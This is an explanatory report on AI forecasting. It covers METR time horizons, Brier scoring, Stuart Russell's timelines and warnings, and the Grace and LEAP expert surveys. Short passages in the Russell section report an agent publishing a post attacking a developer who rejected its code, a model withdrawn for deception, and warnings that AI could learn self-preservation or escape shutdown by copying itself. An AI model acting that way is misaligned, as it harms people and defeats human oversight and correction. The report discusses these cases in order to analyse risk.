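# What experts expect from AI over the next several years, and why forecasts two to three years ahead are harder than one-year forecasts

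## What exactly is being forecast, and how is a forecast judged?

AI forecasting is the young practice of estimating when AI will reach some level of ability and what will follow. The estimates come from surveys of researchers, websites where thousands of people post probabilities, extrapolations of computing power and test scores, and individuals who publish their own dates. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, found that estimates had moved earlier across all the main methods, and that the field lacks a set of forecasts with known outcomes for checking forecasters' accuracy.

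In their account, much of the disagreement over dates comes from people forecasting different things under one name. Some of the disagreement is real, because people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, still reach very different conclusions. But nobody can tell the two kinds apart without first settling what is being forecast.

### Capability, deployment and social change

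Sarma and colleagues separate three stages. The first is capability, when a system with a given ability exists somewhere, probably inside the company that built it. The second is deployment, when that ability enters widely used products or ways of working. The third is social change, which begins when AI measurably affects productivity, jobs, national security or relations between states on a significant scale.

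An example of the gap between the first two came in September 2026, when OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The proof was still subject to independent scrutiny. According to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), it came from an internal model more capable than GPT-6 Astra, the model the company had just released. The public could not use the stronger model.

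Experts disagree about how long the later gap lasts. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, puts transformative economic effects decades away, because methods, applications and adoption each advance at their own pace. A reviewer on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss recent work, illustrates the idea with law firms. Building the next language model is invention, turning it into a legal research tool is innovation, and getting many firms to use the tool is diffusion. American factories adopted electricity two to four decades before the productivity gains showed across the sector, which gives the essay some support. But Sarma and colleagues point out that software spreads almost instantly, that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, and that a capable enough AI might help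 deploy itself. The lag for electricity is therefore good evidence that a lag can exist, but weak evidence about how long the lag for AI will be.

So a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. The stages also matter for choosing triggers, which are observable events, agreed in advance, that require an organisation to review or change its plan. For a safety rule, the trigger should come at the first stage, because a dangerous ability can do harm before it is widely used. For a retraining programme, it can wait for signs in the labour market if the programme's lead time (the time between deciding on it and its taking effect) is short enough.

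### AGI and HLMI

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that does most economically valuable work at human level or better. This definition, which is close to the wording in OpenAI's charter, doesn't specify which work counts or how much is "most". Other definitions differ from it more than they seem to. Under one, AGI is a system that matches a well-educated adult across ten areas of cognition. "Transformative AI", a related term, means AI that affects society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, so a forecast of it is a claim about the third stage and hardly about ability.

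*AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser's September 2026 article in *Scientific American*, reports that AGI arrived several years ago by some older definitions and has yet to arrive by others. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google holds that the first large language models were already general, though barely articulate. Joscha Bach, one of the field's pioneers, objects that a truly intelligent system would not need the whole internet to learn. That same month Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker NVIDIA, declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman spoke of "the AGI era". The AGI Society found that neither named a definition, a test or a threshold, and no generally accepted test exists. If a forecast of "AGI by 2028" doesn't define AGI, there will therefore be no agreement in 2028 on whether it came true.

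Surveys of researchers use a stricter term, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) defines it as arriving when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and asks respondents to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. An older survey used the same abbreviation for machines that could do most human professions as well as a typical person, which is a much lower bar.

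Their 2023 survey also contains the clearest example of how a question's wording can change the forecast date. Besides HLMI, the researchers asked about "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. If machines can do every task, they can presumably do every job, so the two answers should be close. But respondents gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation of labor by 2116. Grace and colleagues do not know why the dates differ so much. Sarma and colleagues mistakenly describe the later date as one that requires economic deployment as well as capability, although the questionnaire told respondents to ignore adoption in both cases.

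### The task time horizon

AGI and HLMI are distant thresholds, and neither comes with a way to measure progress toward it. Forecasters who want something measurable now mostly use the task time horizon, a metric from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It is the length of task, measured by how long the task takes a human, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. The AI then attempts each task six times. Finally METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the human time. If t is the human time for a task and h is the model's 50% time horizon, the curve has the form

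P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where b sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h the fraction is one half, which is all that the headline number means. GPT-5, released in 2025, had a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Its 80% time horizon was only 25 minutes, according to the METR figures that tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, passed on to readers of the forum LessWrong. Those two points fix b at about 0.8, and the curve then gives GPT-5 roughly a one-in-four chance on a task that takes a person eight hours. A time horizon quoted without its success rate is close to meaningless.

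Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a time horizon does not measure how long an AI can work unattended. Time horizons also vary with the kind of work. METR (2026) found that those for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. The estimates are imprecise as well. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recomputed the measure for 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for the AI than tasks of 2 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much easier step than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

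Estimates of the rate of growth are more reliable than estimates of the level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human times could move the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis.

*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported that by November 2026 the best public models had reached tasks that take a person about a working week. METR's tasks are self-contained and have checkable answers, unlike the work in most jobs, so someone who forecasts the time horizon correctly may still be wrong about jobs. METR's update that month, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes the abilities that matter for AI research as getting harder to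 measure. In one of the new, more open-ended tasks, models had to design evaluations for METR to use, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee.

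### Point predictions, probabilities, median dates and scenarios

"AGI will arrive in 2029" is a point prediction, a single outcome with no statement of doubt. "There is a 70% chance of AGI by the end of 2029" is a probability. A median date is the date by which a forecaster gives the event a 50% chance of happening. A group's median forecast is the middle answer when its members' answers are put in order.

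A median date can come with wide uncertainty, though people often read it as a point prediction. On the forecasting platform Metaculus, the question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) at one point showed a median of April 2027 for a modest version of AGI. The middle half of the probability ran from January 2026 to May 2030, so the forecasters as a group gave an even chance that the event would fall outside a window of more than four years.

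The median can also differ from the single most likely year. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2027, 20% in 2028, 15% in 2029, 10% in 2030, and 45% later or never. The most likely year is 2028, but the median is 2030, when the running total first passes 50%. Any forecast with a long tail of late dates will have a similar gap.

A scenario is a coherent account of one possible future, used to test plans and usually given no probability. The best-known example in AI is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published in April 2025. By then the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had moved to a median of 2028 for the explosive phase of AI progress. A co-author explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that the story stayed in 2027 because Kokotajlo still thought that year most likely, and because changing it would have been annoying.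 Several newspapers later reported that the group had pushed back a confident prediction. The group replied in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that it had not been confident, and that the articles had compared an old most likely year with a new median. It conceded that it had not reported its old medians very prominently.

### Forecast range

The forecast range is the time between making a forecast and the date its outcome is known. Many writers call this the "horizon", which can be confused with METR's measure. Three bands are useful: one year, two to three years, and longer. For a forecast made in December 2026, the first band ends in December 2027 and the second in December 2029.

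A forecast's range is the time from the day it was made to its target date, even if that date is close by the time someone reads it. The researchers who in October 2023 gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 made a forecast of about four years. Someone who gives an event a 5% chance by the end of 2027, 25% by the end of 2029 and 50% by 2033 has made three forecasts at different ranges, and the first reaches its target date long before the last.

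### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure of a forecast's accuracy is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not.

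| Stated probability | Score if it happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.9801 |

For a set of forecasts one takes the average. (Brier's original formula gives values twice as large, and some authors still use it.)

Squaring the error penalizes false confidence, so forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they believe. Suppose someone thinks an event is 70% likely. Saying 70% gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Saying 90% to sound decisive gives 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, which is no better than saying 50%. The first row of the table also applies to median dates. Anyone who gives a median of 2030 has put 50% on the event happening by then, and will score 0.25 whether or not it does. A judge therefore needs the rest of the distribution to tell how good the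 forecast was.

Brier scores are comparable only across similar questions. If one in ten listed events happens, a person who says 10% every time averages 0.09 without any insight into which events will happen. A gap between one-year and three-year scores may therefore reflect easier questions as well as better foresight. The score also hardly distinguishes between small probabilities. When a rare disaster doesn't happen, the scores for a 1% forecast and a 5% forecast differ by only 0.0024.

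A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply, so that about 70% of the events given a 70% chance occur. Some American weather forecasters have deliberately overstated the chance of rain, announcing 20% when it was nearer 5%, because the public resents an unexpected soaking more than an unneeded umbrella. Good calibration does not guarantee a useful forecast. If 10% of a set of events occur, someone who gives every event a 10% chance is well calibrated but hasn't identified which events are more likely.

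One outcome cannot show that a probability was wrong, unless the probability was 0% or 100%. An event with a 70% chance still fails to happen three times in ten. But one outcome does provide weak evidence. If one forecaster said 70% and another 30%, and the event happens, the odds that the first had the better estimate rise by a factor of 70/30, or about 2.3. Even ten outcomes provide limited evidence. If a forecaster says 70% about ten separate events that are really coin tosses, seven or more of them will still happen about 17% of the time. Ten AI questions provide even less evidence than ten coin tosses, because one surprising model can decide a dozen such questions on the same day. A scenario with no probabilities attached cannot receive a Brier score. Sarma and colleagues propose that planners ask whether it is plausible, is consequential and requires preparation.

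### Domain experts and superforecasters

A domain expert has professional knowledge of a subject but may have no record as a forecaster. Grace and colleagues note that their respondents, who are experts in AI research, may lack both general forecasting skill and knowledge of the non-technical forces that shape AI. A superforecaster has a record of accurate forecasts across many subjects but may not specialize in any of them.

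On well-specified questions, the pooled forecasts of skilled generalists can match or beat those of experts. It is much less clear whether that skill carries over to unprecedented events many years away. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, experts and superforecasters (generalists with strong forecasting records) still disagreed substantially about the risks of AI after months of structured discussion. The superforecasters' accuracy on earlier questions was not enough to establish which group was right.

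## What does Stuart Russell say about the years ahead?

Stuart Russell is a British computer scientist who has taught at the University of California, Berkeley, since 1986. He is a domain expert rather than a superforecaster, and with Peter Norvig he wrote the field's standard textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. He co-chairs the Expert Group on AI Futures at the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and the OECD consulted him on its AI scenarios.

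Russell expects machines that match people in every respect to arrive within decades, but later than most heads of AI companies say. He rarely names a year. His warnings about less capable systems concern a much nearer future, and one from November 2026 covers only the following twelve months.

### From the 1994 textbook to the 2023 Senate statement

In an interview with the German business newspaper Handelsblatt (2026), Russell recalled that the first edition of the textbook, in 1994, ended with the question of what would happen if the field succeeded. At the time, systems that could pose any risk seemed very far away to him. During a sabbatical in Paris between 2012 and 2014, he concluded that nobody yet had a roadmap to AGI, but that one might be taking shape. He then turned to how people could keep control of such machines.

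Krakovna (2015), in *Stuart Russell on the long-term future of AI*, reported on a public lecture Russell gave in Cambridge about containing AI systems and giving them goals that fit human values. In his abstract, Russell called for "a fundamental reorientation of the field" but did not say when the danger would arrive.

He was more specific in 2019, when Danny Fortson of the *Times* of London interviewed him about his book *Human Compatible*. Russell thought superintelligent machines would arrive "in my kid's lifetime", which Fortson took to mean the next 70 or 80 years. Fortson reported that Russell also admitted he was probably wrong. The forecast is almost impossible to disprove before the end of the century, since an arrival in either 2028 or 2088 would fit it.

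Russell also made a shorter-term guess in that interview. He wanted designers to stop giving machines fixed objectives and instead build machines that start out unsure what people want and learn it by asking questions and watching what they do. He guessed that in ten years people would say they had always thought this was the way to do it. With three years left, the guess looks likely to be wrong. By 2024 his own field had tested the method in the video game Minecraft, but he said it was still some distance from replacing products such as ChatGPT.

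Russell (2023), in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, told a US Senate forum on 6 December 2023 that large language models were "probably a piece of the AGI puzzle", but that nobody yet knew the shape of that piece or which others were missing. He gave no date of his own for AGI, but wrote that every AI researcher he had spoken to in the past year now thought it much closer than before. He cited a Microsoft team that had seen "sparks" of general intelligence in GPT-4, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said he would not be surprised by something like AGI within a decade.

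Russell thought such claims were hard to evaluate because nobody understood how language models worked inside, and human intuition was a poor guide to a system trained on thousands of times more text than any person had read. An answer that looked original might be a blend of existing ones. This supports wide uncertainty, and it weakens confident claims that AGI is distant as much as claims that it is near.

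By the following summer he was more doubtful about language models. In *AI*, a talk to safety researchers, Russell (2024) said that "we are missing many basic concepts" and that language models might be a detour. Norvig, his coauthor on the standard AI textbook, disagreed. He thought the field already had the basic template of AGI, much as the Wright brothers had the basic template of the airplane.

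### "I actually think it'll take longer"

Russell's clearest statement on timing comes from a podcast of 4 December 2025, The Diary Of CEO's *The Man Who Wrote The Book On AI* (2025). The host, Steven Bartlett, read out a list of company heads' forecasts for AGI:

| Company head | Forecast as Bartlett read it out |
|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 2026 or 2027, for "powerful AI" close to AGI |
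| Elon Musk, Tesla | In the 2020s |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Before 2030 |
| Jensen Huang, NVIDIA | In around five years |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | 2030 to 2035 |

"I actually think it'll take longer," Russell replied. The episode's subtitle can easily give the opposite impression, because it suggests that 2030 might be the point of no return. Moments earlier he had called AGI at some point in the coming decades "virtually certain", unless something like a nuclear war intervened or people chose not to build it, which he thought would be extraordinarily difficult.

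Russell expected a delay because he thought companies did not understand how to build AGI. He said they already had far more computing power than it needs, perhaps a thousand times more, so making the machines ten times bigger and faster would not solve the problem.

Russell may disagree with the company heads partly because they define AGI differently. In the Senate statement he defined it as machines that match or exceed people "in every relevant dimension", and on the podcast he added that they should be able to operate robots. This definition is stricter than the one in OpenAI's charter. Nine months after the podcast, Huang declared that AGI had arrived, though he had earlier said it would take around five years.

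In January 2026 Russell told Handelsblatt that his gut feeling was a 25% chance that the necessary breakthroughs would come before the investment bubble burst. Without them, he thought, the bubble would burst because revenue from AI at its current level of ability could not justify the money spent.

That forecast is about which of two events comes first, so it doesn't give a 25% chance of AGI by any particular year. The date it implies depends on how long the bubble would otherwise last. If each event has a constant chance of happening each year, the average wait for the breakthroughs must be three times as long as the bubble's for them to come first a quarter of the time. If the bubble would last three years on average, the average wait for the breakthroughs is nine years, and they have about a 28% chance of arriving within three. If the bubble would last six years on average, the chance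 of their arriving within three years falls to about 15%. Russell gave no such figures, but the calculation shows that someone who expects AGI to take longer than the companies say can still give it a substantial chance of arriving soon.

According to Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell* (2026), a summary of a podcast from February, Russell said that AGI is still several major breakthroughs away. He contrasted programs with circuits such as today's neural networks, in which training adjusts the strength of a vast number of connections. A program can repeat a step as often as a problem requires, so a short program can express what would take an enormous circuit. Russell thought this difference was one reason AI might need billions of examples to learn something that a person learns from four or five.

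The argument is partly convincing, but it applies less well to a whole AI system than to a single network, because a model can also repeat operations by writing out intermediate steps and reading them back, or by writing code and running it. The criticism about poor use of examples is harder to answer.

Russell also doubted that AI had made programmers more productive, because independent studies had found that the time spent checking and repairing its code could cancel the gains. Those studies concerned older models, and task time horizons have since grown to about a working week. If the current approach has a ceiling, it has not yet stopped progress on self-contained tasks. This weakens the case for expecting progress to stall soon, but it does not refute Russell's view of AGI, which by his definition also includes robots and work without easily checked answers.

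### Warnings about the near future

Russell thinks AI can become dangerous before it reaches AGI. Daily Baltic's *Russell warns open-weight AI could put weapons in billions of hands* (2026) summarises an interview with the Estonian broadcaster ERR, published in early November. In the interview, Russell warned that open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, could within a year pose a threat comparable to giving weapons to billions of people. Users could remove the safeguards and use the models to create biological weapons, and nobody could recall the software once it had spread.

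This forecast looks one year ahead, so its outcome should be known by November 2027. It concerns what the models can do, and half of the mechanism was already in place, since Russell had told the Senate in 2023 that removing safeguards from such models was "trivially easy". It is still unclear how much the models can help. The word "could" gives no probability, and a year without an attack would not show that the models lacked the ability. To make the forecast testable, someone would have to specify in advance a laboratory test of what the models enable a novice to do.

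His other warnings in 2026 were mostly about control. At a summit in New Delhi in February he said "we seem to be in the process, today, of losing control", according to NDTV's *We Are Losing Control*. His example was an AI agent that published a blog post accusing a software developer of bias and ego after the developer rejected its code. The agent later removed the post. The incident shows that agents can act against people in ways nobody requested, but it is far less serious than the permanent loss of control that Russell fears most.

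In early October OpenAI scrapped a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after tests showed that it was deceptive. "I think it's about time," Russell told The Information in *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. A month later he returned to the causes of such behaviour at a summit in India, where he warned that systems trained on human data could also learn self-preservation and take "pre-emptive" action against people (Hindustan Times, *Imitation learning could give AI self-preservation instinct*, 2026). In his 2024 talk he had argued that because people pursue goals, a system trained to imitate them closely is likely to acquire goals too, and to pursue them for itself.

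He has also made predictions about work, usually without dates. On The Diary Of A CEO he said that the kinds of jobs that employers fill by the hundred would go away. He told Handelsblatt that once AGI exists, shareholders will replace one chief executive after another, because their competitors have already done so.

### The company heads' estimates of extinction

Russell often quotes other people's estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. On the podcast he gave Amodei's figure as up to 25% and Musk's as 30%. He told Handelsblatt that Emmett Shear, who briefly ran OpenAI, put it at 5% to 50%. Russell called the companies' 25% "a seat of the pants guess" and declines to give an estimate of his own. He says betting on humanity's fate makes sense for aliens watching from a bar, but people can still change the outcome.

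He uses the figures to argue about how much risk is acceptable. He said regulators require nuclear plants to keep the chance of a meltdown below one in a million per year. He suggested a limit of one in 100 million per year for extinction, and concluded that AI would have to become millions of times safer. But he was comparing a total risk with an annual limit. A 25% risk spread evenly over 25 years would be a little over 1% a year, still about a million times his limit. The correction hardly changes his conclusion, which still depends on a guess about the total risk.

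### Rutherford and Szilard

Russell argues that AGI may not be far off even if it needs new ideas. His favourite example comes from nuclear physics. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who hoped to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read about the speech in the next day's newspaper. He later said that he thought of the nuclear chain reaction while waiting at a traffic light.

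Rutherford was thinking of the method he knew, which was to fire particles at atoms one at a time. Most of the particles missed, and the process used far more energy than it released. Szilard's idea was to find an element whose atoms would each absorb one neutron and release two. Those two would set off two more atoms, then four, then eight, and after about eighty doublings the reaction would reach every atom in a kilogram of uranium.

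Fortson retells the story as Russell gave it, but goes too far in saying that Szilard "worked out how to do it". Szilard may have had the principle within a day, but he had no suitable element and spent years looking for one. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found the evidence of uranium fission only in December 1938. The first reactor ran in Chicago four years later, and the first atomic bombs exploded in 1945, twelve years after Szilard had the idea.

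Russell believes the world already has more than enough computing power for AGI. If he is right, a new idea in AI could take effect much faster than Szilard's did, because nobody would first have to build an industry like the one that enriched uranium. But this argument depends heavily on his factor of a thousand, and he offered no calculation for it on the podcast.

The obvious objection is that this is one famous success, and someone who told only stories of delay could argue just as easily that technologies take much longer than experts expect. In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would learn to control the release of fusion energy within two decades. Seventy years later, no fusion plant supplies electricity to the public. In 1984 the US health secretary, Margaret Heckler, hoped to have an AIDS vaccine ready for testing in about two years. Four decades later,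 doctors still had no vaccine to give.

Russell's story shows that a distinguished expert can dismiss something just before the crucial idea appears, but we can't estimate how often that happens from one case. To do that, we would have to list the technologies that experts considered distant at some past date, without choosing them by outcome, and count how many arrived soon afterwards.

Russell's own belief that several breakthroughs are missing also limits the analogy, because a sudden arrival is much less likely when it requires several breakthroughs in a row. If one breakthrough is missing, with an average wait of ten years and a constant chance of arriving at any time, it has about a 10% chance of coming within one year and 26% within three. If three breakthroughs must come one after another, with the same total average wait of ten years, the chances of having all three fall to about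 0.4% and 6%.

Still, the Rutherford story is a reason not to take comfort from Russell's own forecast. Rutherford judged the method he knew correctly but was wrong about what other methods might achieve. Russell is also judging a known method when he says that making language models larger will not lead to AGI. He could be right, and AGI could still arrive early by another route, so he can expect a long wait and still oppose complacency. Unpredictable breakthroughs like this are one reason long AI forecasts go wrong.

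### The message from the aliens

His second argument does not depend on knowing the date. In *Human Compatible* he imagines a superior alien civilisation emailing humanity to warn that it will arrive in 30 to 50 years. Humanity replies with an automatic out-of-office message. The reply is absurd because such an arrival would clearly call for preparation, even with the date uncertain by twenty years.

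Russell made the same case to the Senate without the alien analogy. He wrote that it was "far better to prepare now and then find we have plenty of time" than to start too late. Preparing too early wastes some money and effort, while preparing too late could be impossible to put right.

How soon to begin, though, depends on how long the preparations take. If the aliens will come no earlier than 30 years from now and preparing takes 10, humanity can wait 20 years and still be ready. The message alone justifies starting today only if preparing might take 30 years or more, or if nobody knows how long it will take.

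Russell thinks nobody can say how long it will take to learn to control machines more capable than people, because nobody has shown how to do it. Social reforms are also slow. On The Diary Of A CEO, he pointed out that Oxford took 125 years from the first proposal for a geography degree to its approval. Education systems would need to adapt to AGI much faster than that, even if it arrives when he expects rather than when the company heads do.

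The weakest part of the comparison with aliens is its assumption that they are certain to come. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, said in 2015 that worrying about killer robots was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell replied that the better comparison was a plan to move the whole human race to Mars without asking what people would breathe there. Russell's comparison is the fairer one, because companies are now spending enormous sums openly trying to build AGI.

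Preparing for AGI is also difficult because, if it requires ideas that nobody has had yet, safety methods designed for today's language models may not work on it. That is a reason to favour preparations that would help with many kinds of AI, such as the ability to shut a system down, over those that depend on one design. Russell told ERR that a universal shutdown mechanism for AI agents would be hard to build but necessary. It would need a secret code that a dangerous model could not decipher, disable or escape by copying itself.

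## What do surveys of experts say, and how far can they be trusted?

Russell's view of the dates could be common or rare among AI researchers. Two large efforts have asked many experts the same questions. Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers in 2022 and 2023. The Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies how well people predict events, has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) since June 2025. The panel's members answer a new set of questions about once a month.

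### The surveys of AI researchers

In the summer of 2022, Grace and colleagues invited researchers who had published in the previous year at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, to take a survey. Of those contacted, 17% (738 people) took part. In October 2023 they ran the survey again with four more publication venues, and 15% (2,778 people) took part.

Such low rates would distort the results if the people who ignored the invitation held different views. The team paid participants, said little about the subject beforehand, and found that most groups responded at similar rates. Fewer than 8% of respondents had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than people. Enthusiasts are therefore unlikely to have dominated the survey, but most of the dates come from people who had not thought hard about the question.

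Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and took the year in which the average reached 50%.

| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation of labor |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, then 13 years earlier in the next 14 months, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. Individual respondents' forecasts did not move closer together. Meanwhile, 15 of the 18 tasks that the 2016 survey covered had later dates in the newer surveys. The earlier HLMI date and later task dates can both be right, because HLMI depends on the hardest task, but they suggest that respondents did not derive their HLMI dates from their forecasts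 for individual tasks.

Grace and colleagues also asked other researchers about their summary of Russell's main worry, that a highly advanced AI may give people exactly what they ask for rather than what they want. In 2023, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. Respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that the long-run result of HLMI would be extremely bad, for example human extinction.

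### How wording changes the dates

The unexplained gap between the forecast dates for HLMI and full automation of labor has exceeded 60 years in all three surveys. Grace and colleagues point to two differences in the questionnaire that might matter. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering about full automation of labor, respondents had to estimate when the jobs of truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher would be automated, and then think of a job that would be among the last to be automated.

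The second difference looks more important. Someone who has just thought about the occupation they consider hardest to automate will probably give a later date than someone who has thought about "every task" in the abstract. But nobody has shown this, and a researcher who wanted to would have to change one feature of the questionnaire at a time.

Grace and colleagues tested whether the format of a question changes the forecasts. They randomly assigned half of the respondents to receive fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and give probabilities. The other half received fixed probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90%, and gave years. The first group put a 50% chance on high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arriving within 34 years, by about 2057. The second put the same chance on it arriving within 17 years, by about 2040. Because the groups were assigned at random, the difference must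 come from the format. The published date of 2047 combines both groups' answers.

This 17-year gap is larger than the 13-year shift between the surveys. The shift is still real, because the wording stayed the same, and it was statistically clear among respondents given fixed probabilities. As with METR's time horizons, the change over time is more trustworthy than the level.

Wording can matter even more when the probabilities are small. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of the existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the researchers asked. The estimates were much lower when people first saw the odds of other rare events. AI researchers may be less suggestible. In the 2023 survey, the median answers to three versions of a question about extinction were 5% or 10%, though the versions differed in what they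 asked about and all used the same form of answer.

Anyone who plans around a survey date should therefore check the exact wording the respondents read. The framing effect matters only if the decision would differ between 2040 and 2057, and in that case the survey cannot show which date is right.

### A panel that answers every month

LEAP avoids some of these problems. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its first three rounds, which surveyed 339 experts: 119 in AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 employees of AI companies and 68 economists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year, plus prizes for accuracy, and each question has rules for deciding the outcome. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, and the median superforecaster spent 90.

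The panel has a selection problem of its own. Only about 7% of the roughly 4,000 people on the institute's recruitment lists completed a survey. Of the experts who responded, 28% had ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people work on risks from AI, compared with 14% of those on the original lists. Employees of the top AI companies made up 8% of respondents but 18% of the people on the lists. Murphy and colleagues gave the under-represented groups more weight, and the main results hardly changed. But weighting can only correct for recorded traits, so it can't show whether the economists who joined find AI more exciting than those who didn't.

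The median expert expected AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, up from about 4% in late 2024. They expected AI to use 7% of the country's electricity by 2030 and 12% by 2040. They also expected the number of white-collar jobs to grow by 2% between 2025 and the end of 2030, compared with 6.8% if the recent trend continued.

These medians leave out a great deal of uncertainty. Panelists usually also gave 25th and 75th percentiles, and Murphy and colleagues pooled all the answers into a single distribution for each question. The table shows two questions that the panel answered in mid-2025, one about the share of American ride-hailing trips in self-driving cars and the other about the share of sales of newly approved American drugs that would come from drugs discovered with AI.

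| Question | Year | Middle of the pooled forecast | Middle half of the pooled forecast | Share of variance between experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving trips | 2027 | 7.1% | 2.7% to 20.1% | 47% |
| Self-driving trips | 2030 | 19.2% | 6.9% to 46.2% | 47% |
| AI-discovered drugs | 2027 | 2.5% | 1.1% to 6.8% | 59% |
| AI-discovered drugs | 2030 | 6.0% | 2.4% to 15.7% | 59% |
| AI-discovered drugs | 2040 | 22.8% | 8.4% to 53.8% | 52% |

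The ranges widen quickly in percentage points, from 17 points to 39 for self-driving trips, but they do not widen in proportion. In every row, the top of the range is between six and eight times the bottom. This is odd, because uncertainty about a growth rate should compound. If a quantity may grow by either 50% or 100% a year, the high path is about twice the low one after two and a half years and nearly five times after five and a half. A share cannot exceed 100%, which limits the top of some ranges, but this hardly explains the range for drugs in 2030. The panelists may be underestimating how much more uncertain 2030 is than 2027.

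The last column comes from a standard result in statistics:

total variance = average variance within each expert's forecast + variance between the experts' central estimates

Across all the questions where panelists could express doubt, 51% of the variance came from differences between experts and 49% from each expert's own uncertainty. So an official who consults one randomly chosen expert, and gets an honest range, will typically see only about half of the variance, or a range about 70% as wide as the panel's in standard deviation (the square root of 0.49). For assisted working hours, the share of variance between experts rose from 35% for 2025 to 47% for 2030, but the other two questions in the table do not support a general pattern of experts diverging as they forecast further ahead.

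Profession does not explain the disagreement. Murphy and colleagues compared each pair of the four expert groups on every question about AI progress. They found statistically significant differences in 7.8% of the comparisons, while chance alone would produce about 5%. Economists did not appear more sceptical than computer scientists, though the panel may have been too small to show a difference. Experts and superforecasters also gave similar answers on most questions. Where they differed, superforecasters usually expected less progress.

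### The correction to the first report

The institute asked the experts on its LEAP panel what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose "rapid" over "moderate" and "slow" as the best description of AI progress. In the "rapid" scenario, AI outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer on its own. The average expert answered 23%, which the first version of the LEAP report incorrectly described as a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030.

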